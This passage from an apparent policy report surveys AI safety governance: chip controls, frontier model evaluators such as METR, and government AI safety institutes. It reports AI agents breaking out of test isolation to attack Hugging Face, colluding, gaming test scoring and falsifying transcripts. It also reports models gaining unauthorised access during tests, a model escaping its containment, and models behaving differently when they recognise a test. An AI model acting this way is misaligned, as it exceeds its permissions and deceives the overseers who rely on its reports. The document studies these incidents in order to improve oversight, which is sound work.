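| US export controls, from October 2022 | Restrict sales to China of leading AI chips and the tools to make them | Rivalry with China |
| US and EU chips acts | Provide about $50 billion each for semiconductor manufacturing | Industrial policy |
| Public computing programmes in the US, UK and EU | Give researchers and others outside large companies access to compute | Wider access and domestic capacity |
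| US threshold of 10^26 operations (revoked) | Required notice of large training runs and the results of safety tests | Safety and security |
| EU threshold of 10^25 operations | Requires safety testing and reports of serious incidents | Safety |
| Chip Security Act (a bill) | Would require location verification on exported chips | Preventing smuggling to China |

Only the two thresholds were mainly about what a dangerous model might do, whoever built it, and only the European one remains. The October 2022 rules mentioned AI, but they described a military danger. According to one rule, China was using supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to improve surveillance of its citizens.

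People who worried about advanced AI still seem likely to have had some influence on the controls. CSET had been recommending controls since 2019, and Khan, according to IFP, where he is now a fellow, has been a director at the National Security Council, the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy, and an adviser to the House committee on China. But the first Trump administration had begun to restrict Chinese firms without this kind of help, and CSET's case rested largely on national advantage, which officials could accept without ever having thought about uncontrolled AI. CSET's later work often made that case in purely military terms. Its *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, nearly all American-designed.

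The think tanks are harder to sort because the same work can serve both purposes. *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, studied Chinese factories because their progress would affect how capable Chinese AI systems become and how much smuggling to expect. It called these open problems in AI governance. The Center for a New American Security said little about safety in its case for tracking chips. CNAS (2026) argued that chips were scarce, that American companies needed them, and that the Chinese Communist Party could use exported ones against American interests.

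Even organisations founded to prevent catastrophe now cite rivalry with China when they argue for chip controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act, saying that smugglers had diverted an estimated 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, where they were used for missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs. On another page it wrote that "America's AI advantage depends on controlling our chips." Its staff may believe this, or may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade Congress, or both. Heim said in 2023 that his work on chips had drawn him into China policy, which he had thought little about before.

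Some people who worry about extinction write only about China, so published arguments don't reliably show who belongs in a narrow count of this field. The public record supports only a rough division of credit. Concern about catastrophic risk motivated much of the early research and the thresholds, while most of the money, and nearly all of the rules that still bind companies in the United States, came from rivalry and industrial policy.

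No one seems to have published a count of the field, whether narrowly or broadly defined, since mid-2023. Individual careers show how jobs have multiplied, but not how many there are. Nikita Lalwani, for example, has held government posts that a broad count would include. According to her Carnegie Endowment profile, she covered semiconductors, AI and export controls at the National Security Council and helped set up the Commerce Department's office for chip subsidies.

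### Security mechanisms built into chips

The newcomers have concentrated on who may buy chips. Far less work has gone into how chips could enforce rules after they are sold. Location verification is the simplest way to do this and the closest to being used. In one version, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which returns a reply that only it could have signed. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If a chip that should be in Texas can't answer a server there in time, it is probably somewhere else.

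More ambitious mechanisms would restrict what the owner can do. A chip might connect at high speed to only a few others, which would make it useful for ordinary work but not for training a frontier model. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield pointed out in 2024 that no such chip existed. They also described a more speculative system in which several parties would each hold part of a digital key, so no company or government could start a very large training run alone. According to BlueDot Impact, researchers have proposed specific designs for such mechanisms, but nobody has tested them at scale.

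Heim was wary of the enthusiasm for these ideas. He told Wiblin that policymakers he spoke to "just always love hardware" and assumed it would work. He replied that the security of an iPhone had taken years of effort, and that someone with enough money could probably still break it. An owner with physical access to a chip can also try to tamper with it, so he preferred to keep chips in the data centres of trusted cloud companies, whose customers never touch the hardware.

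The same disagreement has reached Congress. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls location verification a proven technology that needs no "kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that it would give attackers a new way into the systems the chips run. Which side is right depends on design details that few people outside the chip companies can check.

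The bill would leave the harder mechanisms for later. PolicyRisk's analysis, *Chip Security Act*, says that location verification would become mandatory 180 days after enactment. The Commerce Department would have a year to study further methods, such as preventing tampering and verifying what a chip is computing, and could then require them within another two years. If Congress passed the bill at the end of 2026, these requirements might not apply until the end of 2029. By then, at the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimates, training a model equal to one from 2026 would take less than a twentieth of the compute.

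There is no current count of the people doing this work. In 2023, 80,000 Hours reported that on some aspects of AI hardware, nobody working to reduce existential risk was an expert, and Heim said that think tanks, governments and AI companies all lacked technical staff. Both statements are more than three years old and came from people who were recruiting. The continued lack of large-scale tests is better evidence that few people work on this, although it could equally mean that the problem is hard or that chip companies have had no reason to pay for a solution. A legal requirement would quickly give them a reason, since Nvidia and its competitors would have to assign engineers to location verification whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk.

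## Frontier model evaluations: from a few small teams to many evaluators

Regulators can use a compute threshold to identify large models, but someone has to test a model to learn whether it could do serious harm. At the start of 2023, Beth Barnes ran ARC Evals, a small project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and planned to examine each new generation of models for signs that they could cause a catastrophe.

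Other people were already testing models for dangerous behaviour, but Barnes thought most of them were building cheap, automated tests for early signs of properties that future models might have. Her team did slower and more expensive work, much of it by hand, to work out how to recognise a model that was already dangerous. It concentrated on models that could spread and sustain themselves without human help. She said the team lacked the capacity to study other dangers, such as models that help someone build a biological weapon or that push large numbers of users in a particular direction. The team was hiring, but not many people had applied, and some told her they had assumed it already had enough candidates, much as Heim had assumed about compute.

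### From a threat to a test

A dangerous-capability evaluation begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could cause a disaster. The evaluators work out what the system would have to do at each stage, pick the hardest steps and turn them into tasks. They then get the best performance they can from the model and compare it with a threshold. If the model falls well short, they can argue that it cannot yet cause this particular disaster.

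Barnes's team at ARC Evals chose to focus on the danger of autonomous replication, which it defined as a model's ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Many routes to catastrophe seemed to involve this ability, and a model would probably gain it before it could rapidly improve itself. In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Barnes explained that the threshold was whether a model could plausibly replicate if no human resisted. The team deliberately ignored the chance that people would notice the copies and shut them down.

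Most of the effort goes into elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do with good tools and instructions. A model may fail a task today only because it lacks software that a programmer will write next month. When Barnes's team tested OpenAI's GPT-4, they had no good way to connect it to the internet, so a person browsed the web following the model's instructions. Barnes considered this fair because she expected models to browse for themselves soon, and by the time of the interview they could. The testers sometimes picked the best of several outputs, or corrected one kind of mistake to see whether the model would then succeed or get stuck somewhere else. They could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted), although this would have better shown what later users might get it to do.

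Models of that period were still far from the threshold. During one of the team's tasks, an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, searched a file, got a blank result, and made up a summary of what it had found. ARC Evals reported that even the most capable public models seemed unable to take fairly basic steps towards replication. It also said that its tests weren't yet robust and that it hadn't completed an authoritative evaluation of any model.

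Tests like these are costly and rely on the tester's judgement. Barnes didn't think the cost mattered much. She argued that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model should spend at least a few per cent of that on checking whether it is dangerous. She found subjectivity harder to deal with, because a safety standard is of little use if the result depends on whether the auditor likes the company. Her answer was to write down the testers' procedure in as much detail as possible, but she expected that some discretion would always remain.

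### Safety policies create a demand for tests

A test result makes no difference unless someone has agreed to act on it. In early 2023 Barnes's colleagues, with advisers including Paul Christiano, then head of ARC, developed a form of agreement that companies might accept. ARC Evals announced in September that it would leave ARC and, according to the group's own list of updates, published its case for "responsible scaling policies" a week later. In December it became an independent nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

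These documents are now usually called frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it isn't yet prepared to handle and the safeguards it will need by the time its models have those capabilities. Chris Painter, then METR's policy director, described a typical case in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025). If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would need strong assurance that the model would refuse, and enough security to stop anyone from stealing the model and training the refusals away. A developer without those safeguards would halt work on more capable models until it had them.

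Painter valued the policies partly because people who disagree about the pace of AI progress can all accept them. Somebody who thinks dangerous capabilities are decades away loses nothing by promising to respond if they appear. Companies first committed to writing such policies at an international summit in Seoul, and by February 2025 up to 20 had signed.

The companies then needed tests, so they asked METR which evaluations could stand in for each threshold and which outside partners could run them. Painter also thought the policies had led companies to hire more safety and security staff, because executives could see that this work might one day delay a product. METR advises companies on writing these policies, so he was not a neutral source, but his explanation is plausible. It would also explain why demand for evaluators could grow quickly without any law requiring companies to use them.

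The policies also changed which dangers evaluators studied. Some early versions referred to autonomous replication, but Painter came to worry more about AI systems that could automate AI research. Once a company's models can do that, it becomes very hard to predict the limits of its next models, and so to rule out any of the other threats.

### Who does the testing now

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists three organisations that mainly do evaluations: METR with 31 full-time equivalents, Apollo Research with 19 and the British government's AI Security Institute with 50. It gives 2023 as the founding year of all three. Their total of 100 is about a sixth of the technical safety staff he counted. He gives only one figure for each organisation, and ARC Evals described itself in 2023 only as "a small team", so these numbers are not enough to calculate a reliable growth rate.

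The count also leaves out many people who test models. McAleese put staff at AI companies and universities under other headings, although Anthropic, for example, has a Frontier Red Team and its own risk assessors. His category also omits commercial evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by October 2026 the company was working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations. A broad count would surely be well over 100, but no one seems to have made one.

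Besides testing models before release, outside evaluators now examine how developers use and monitor AI agents internally. Barnes argued in 2023 that a company's internal use of a model could be almost as risky as a public launch. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they used internally, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. They spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's too, joined by a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and found new vulnerabilities in both companies' systems. Apollo has also begun to work inside a developer, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes a first pilot with OpenAI.

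Evaluators now also investigate accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

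The investigators had to review about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though on a small scale. According to The Decoder, METR had estimated that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Six days was very little by that standard, even with three capable people and a cooperative company.

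### Who gets access, and who pays

Most of the relevant evidence belongs to the companies, so an evaluator can see only what a company agrees to show. The terms of METR's work varied considerably over a few months in 2026.

| Subject of METR's work | What METR could see | What the company could do to the published text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face (August) | Transcripts and messages, over six days at OpenAI | Redact non-public information |
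| Anthropic's case that misalignment risk was low (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto publication or redact; Anthropic did neither |
| How far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (November) | A private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data | Redact; Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The last row shows why the public doesn't always learn more when evaluators get more access. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers couldn't check them against most of the best evidence. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable worry for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

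Anthropic has since gone further than it did for the October review. Six METR employees now work in its offices with access like that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. The company compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside banks.

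The critic SE Gyges rejected that comparison when Anthropic first promised to embed evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argued that METR had too few staff, lacked real independence and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to withdraw from an audit.

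METR doesn't take payment for these assessments, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, worth roughly $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. It also depends on the companies for access. Its investigators acknowledged that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern affected some of their choices in drafting and in negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It is hard to see how an evaluator could be fully operationally independent while the company controls access to the building and the data.

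METR staff have argued that companies' willingness to share access and information limits outside evaluation more than METR's own capacity does. If they're right, adding evaluators will achieve little unless companies share more or a government makes them. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

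### Whether a test can rule out danger

An evaluation that fails to find a dangerous capability is much harder to interpret than one that finds it, because someone with better tools might later succeed with the same model. Barnes therefore wanted auditors to have a set budget for improving a model before judging it. She also wanted companies to predict how far outside tools would advance over the following year, and to face more frequent tests if they underestimated the progress.

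Painter warned in 2025 that the argument that models are safe because they lack dangerous abilities was getting weaker. METR had spent months designing AI research tasks that would keep skilled people busy for eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Once models pass the hardest tests anyone can build, evaluators can no longer point to failed tasks as evidence of safety. Developers must then argue that a capable model won't misuse its abilities, or that their safeguards would stop it if it tried.

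Testing supports that kind of argument much less well. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that evaluators run *n* independent trials without seeing a problem. The chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If we set this equal to 5%, *p* is about 3/*n*. A thousand trials without a failure would therefore still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. This bound holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

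In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Anthropic had based this argument partly on its alignment work and safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested. If the models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, the argument will weaken as models become more capable.

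In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had updated that threshold since its previous risk report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but while it writes both the threshold and the case for being below it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision improves the definition or just suits the company.

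Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, thinks the science isn't yet advanced enough to support the way people talk about auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she wrote that there were no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this were too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wanted outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators' work, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing friendly evaluators.

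### The dispute over crowding

Nobody in this debate seems to have argued outright that too many people do evaluations. The best case for calling the field crowded comes from McAleese's numbers. In 2023 Barnes had a small team and few applicants, and by 2025 three organisations had 100 people between them, not counting companies or universities. 80,000 Hours expects diminishing returns to have set in by roughly that size. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Someone building one more general test of autonomous agents would now be working alongside several well-funded teams, so Barnes's old appeal for applicants is a poor guide to how much that person would add.

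Gyges, by contrast, thinks METR is too small for the job Anthropic has given it, and demand from other companies may soon make the shortage worse. Six people would be about a fifth of METR's staff if it still had the 31 people it had in 2025. Placing six at each of the four companies in the early 2026 pilot would take 24 people, leaving seven for everything else. Anthropic and other companies have also pledged, in an accord with the White House, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

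Illinois has made a similar expectation law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), its statute is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. This is close to what Barnes wanted in 2023, which was for friendly companies to adopt good standards voluntarily and for governments to make them compulsory afterwards. But if Cotra is right that the methods don't yet exist, a legal duty that comes before them could draw in hundreds of auditors who check whether a company followed its own procedures, without anyone learning whether those procedures work.

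There is already some evidence that the quality of evaluators matters as much as their number. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods made results hard to compare, EconoTimes reported. She added that testers who examine only a model can miss what it does when other software turns it into an agent. A poorly run test can also cause damage directly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. One outside partner, which IT Brief New Zealand identified as Irregular, built all four tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

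Barnes had anticipated some of this in 2023, when she was setting up a board to review her own team's riskier experiments. Adding an inexperienced evaluator could therefore do more harm than good, which counting evaluators doesn't measure.

The shortage is also worse for some dangers than for others. Barnes's team had no capacity for two threats, biological weapons and mass persuasion. Biological weapons now appear in companies' safety policies and have specialist evaluators, but mass persuasion has drawn less attention, at least in the policies. Painter's main examples of dangers with policy thresholds in 2025 were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model that gradually influences millions of users might never cross any of those thresholds, so a developer could comply with such a policy without testing for mass persuasion.

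## Government AI safety institutes: from a proposal to a network of agencies

Private evaluators can test a company's models only on terms the company accepts. A government could in principle demand access and act on the results, but in 2021 no government had an agency for testing the most capable AI models. That August, Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments learn to measure AI themselves. Anthropic was then a new company whose models such an agency would eventually have to test.

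### What Whittlestone and Clark asked for

Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but they mostly learned about AI by convening experts. Whittlestone and Clark thought this was too slow and haphazard. Facial recognition and deepfakes had surprised officials, although researchers had been developing the technology for more than a decade.

Whittlestone and Clark used "measurement" to mean collecting information that reduces uncertainty, and "monitoring" to mean doing so repeatedly to reveal changes. Their main example was bias. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that vision systems from IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and two other companies performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of more than a hundred facial recognition systems and reported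 significant disparities between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like these continuously, because companies keep updating their systems.

They also wanted governments to follow AI research before it led to products. Officials could count papers, track scores on standard tests, and estimate how much computing power each advance had required. If methods of attacking software were improving faster than methods of defending it, a government could put more money into defence. They suggested modest pilot projects, such as a national record of harm caused by AI systems or a survey of who controlled the talent, data and chips.

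Governments could pay universities or companies to do some of this work, but Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should set the objectives and keep the core data themselves. That would give the state its own technical staff, who could also advise other departments. It would also make it harder for companies to control the standards and "mark their own work".

Catastrophic risk was a minor part of the proposal, cited mostly as one reason to have an early-warning system. According to a footnote, governments would examine products that any customer could buy and would not seek special access to companies' internal information, though such access later became the institutes' most valued privilege.

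### The British institute

Britain acted first, announcing a taskforce on the most capable AI models in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government soon appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair it. That November, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that such models might cause catastrophic harm. At the summit, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

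In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and help with making chemical or biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Whittlestone and Clark had used bias to explain why governments needed to measure AI. The organisers of the later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi also dropped "safety" from the title.

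The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, and teams for policy, operations and strategy. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Developers let the institute test leading models before release. It has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion and is distributing over £15 million in research grants.

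McAleese's figure of 50 for the institute in 2025 covers only full-time safety researchers, while the institute's own figure of 100 covers everyone in a technical job. The two figures may describe the same organisation at the same time, so it would be wrong to conclude from them that the institute had doubled in size.

The institute's budget is no longer growing. In *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030*, DSIT (2025), the science department that houses the institute, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, which according to a footnote is "to maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, the 2029/30 budget will buy about 16% less than the 2025/26 budget did. Over the same period, the department plans to more than double the annual budget of ARIA, its agency for speculative research, from £184 million to £400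 million.

DSIT warns that these figures are only a guide and that it may move money between programmes, but they don't suggest that ministers expect the institute to expand as AI does. In the terms of the 80,000 Hours formula, Britain went from nothing to a large public body in about two years, then planned to add almost no further resources.

In July 2026, for example, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested whether Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would help with cyberattacks. Khanna (2026) wrote to the US Commerce Secretary that they found the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development" or offensive operations. Khanna adds that in August, during tests by others, the model escaped from the environment meant to contain it and reached the open internet.

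In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark listed AI systems that attack or defend software on their own among the things governments should watch for in published research. They expected officials to find early signs of such systems in papers and code, but five years later the institutes were running the attacks themselves in exercises.

### The American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. According to NIST's list of releases, the institute also ran joint pre-release tests with its British counterpart, and the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of such bodies in San Francisco.

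In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Trump administration also expanded the agency's work, directing it in the AI Action Plan to study Chinese models, including whether they repeated Communist Party talking points. In May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, three more companies (Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) signed agreements that provide for tests before release. The agency then had better access to models than at any time under President Biden.

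Its leadership was much less secure. In April 2026 the administration removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility towards that company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, but Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced him out. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director, and the Commerce Department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

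It still hadn't done so in November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader, had lost staff and stopped publishing its research. By then the agency had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

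The lack of a permanent head is by itself weak evidence of decline, since the British institute also lists an interim director. Losing two directors in four months is more serious, particularly because the agency's access depends on companies' trust.

#### What the agency stopped publishing

The dispute over publication began in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

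Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the agency publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that businesses need to know about the security flaws the agency had found in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Khanna complained that recent assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the AI Action Plan had called for assessing both.

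The American agency has continued to publish some of its work, however. NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and its successor, released in August. The British and American bodies also issued their findings on Kimi K3. More recently, the American agency has published practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. It has also issued a draft guide to measuring "uplift", how much better people do a task with AI than without it, and is taking comments until February 2027.

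The list has no comparable assessment of an American model from the same months, although American companies make the strongest models and had agreed to let the agency test them. The pause therefore seems to have deprived outsiders of what would have been the most informative reports on frontier models.

#### Who controls it, and what it costs

In April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the agency. By October the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior staff to the White House to report to the same two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others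 thought that being closer to the president might bring the agency more prominence and money.

It has little money now. Congress allotted it at most $10 million for 2026, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. At a hypothetical $250,000 a year per employee for pay and overheads, $10 million would support 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

A bill that would establish the agency in law passed the House science committee unanimously in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the agency again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient. He proposed raising it to $100 million a year, which would have exceeded the British institute's budget, and removing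 a cap on how many technical experts the agency could hire.

He withdrew both amendments, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers. Even the lower figure would double the agency's funding, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. A permanent legal basis might matter more, because it would make the agency harder to abolish or reorganise, though it wouldn't necessarily protect its directors.

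The American agency shows that a field can fill and then partly empty, at least in public. Changes outside public view are harder to judge, because the June order gave work to the NSA, whose staff and budget are mostly secret. In October the president also put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of AI policy. Clayton leads a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. The federal government may well employ more people to test AI in late 2026 than it did two years earlier. If so, a count based on public team pages would miss the increase.

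Whittlestone and Clark had accepted that some monitoring for national security would depend on classified data, but most of the benefits they listed depended on publication. A ranking of systems, for instance, would have to be public to help buyers choose and push companies to improve.

### Counting institutes

Other governments followed Britain and the United States within about 15 months. The table gives approximate figures, most from the time of launch. A dash means there is no clear figure.

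| Body | Founded | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023, from an April 2023 taskforce | More than 100 technical | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year |
| US CAISSI | November 2023 | — | Up to $10 million in 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | More than 125, for all its work on AI | About €47 million initially |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | — | — |
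| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | — | S$50 million over five years, for its host centre |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | — | C$50 million over five years |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | About 30 planned | — |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Draws on partner institutions | — |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Draws on existing institutions | — |

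The table lists bodies from nine governments or blocs, but they differ too much for the count to be a good measure of how much capacity has been built since the start of 2023. The EU's AI Office is a regulator that also promotes the use of AI, so only some of its staff work on dangerous models. Singapore gave the role to an existing university research centre. India and China each relied on a group of existing institutions, so they may have gained coordination and a name but few additional researchers.

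Economists have a way to correct a count for unequal size, which they use to measure how concentrated a market is. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are each body's share of the total budget, the effective number of bodies is

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …).

Four of the bodies in the table have annual budgets that can be roughly compared in US dollars. Britain spends about $80 million a year, the United States $10 million, Singapore $8 million and Canada $7 million. Britain's share of the total is 76%. The effective number of budgets is about 1.7, on a scale where four equal budgets give 4 and the result approaches 1 as one budget comes to dominate.

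The Singapore figure covers more than AI safety, and the calculation leaves out Japan, Korea and the EU, any of which would raise the result. It also counts money equally everywhere, although a regulator with legal powers may be able to demand information from a company that a richer research institute can only request. Even so, much of the measurable capacity of the dozen countries said to have institutes is in one building in London, so a budget cut there would matter more than the opening of several new bodies elsewhere.

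Some of the smaller institutes have also chosen different work. Japan AISI has published a framework for responding to AI incidents, based on the premise that "incidents are inevitable". The institute argues that ordinary guidance on computer incidents doesn't cover systems whose reasons nobody can observe and whose abnormal behaviour nobody can control. An organisation that can't tell how far a problem has spread may shut down far more than necessary, so Japan AISI asks whether operators can see what a system is doing and contain it. The framework is useful to a hospital or a bank, but it can't be used to determine whether the next frontier model is dangerous.

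The institutes can partly make up for their small size by working together. Governments agreed to form a network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and ten members, including Kenya, France and Australia, took part in its launch that November. India and China were not among them. The network later dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. According to NIST, it has since published a list of key practices and open questions in measurement. Shared methods save small institutes from developing their own, but they don't give an institute with a handful of staff the means to test a frontier model.

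### Mandates and catastrophic risk

The British and American governments both took "safety" out of their institutes' names in 2025, but the institutes' work changed in different ways. Britain dropped bias and speech from its institute's remit, which probably raised the share of staff who work on catastrophic risks, or at least didn't lower it. Britain's AI Security Institute still studies whether AI systems behave as intended, how to control them if they don't, and whether they could copy themselves or evade control. It also studies how AI might influence people's views.

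The American mandate moved away from these questions. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six duties, which include testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", comparing American and foreign systems, looking for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' models, and working to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The page doesn't mention loss of control among the risks, and the word "demonstrable" could exclude it, since people who worry about it mostly fear something that hasn't happened yet.

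The agency's output has also shifted towards rivalry with China. Four of the six newest items on NIST's list concern Chinese models. They still bear on catastrophic risk, because a freely available model that will attempt cyberattacks is dangerous whoever built it. The agency has also published research on how AI agents cheat in tests, which is important to people worried about misaligned systems. But an official who tests Kimi K3 to compare China with America may stop once she knows which country is ahead, even though someone worried about uncontrolled AI would want to keep testing.

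A narrow count is hard to apply to these bodies because staff rarely publish their reasons, and a new minister can redirect a whole team without anyone leaving. The count might reasonably include most of the researchers at Britain's institute. It might include a minority of the staff at America's smaller agency, though that number could change with the next director.

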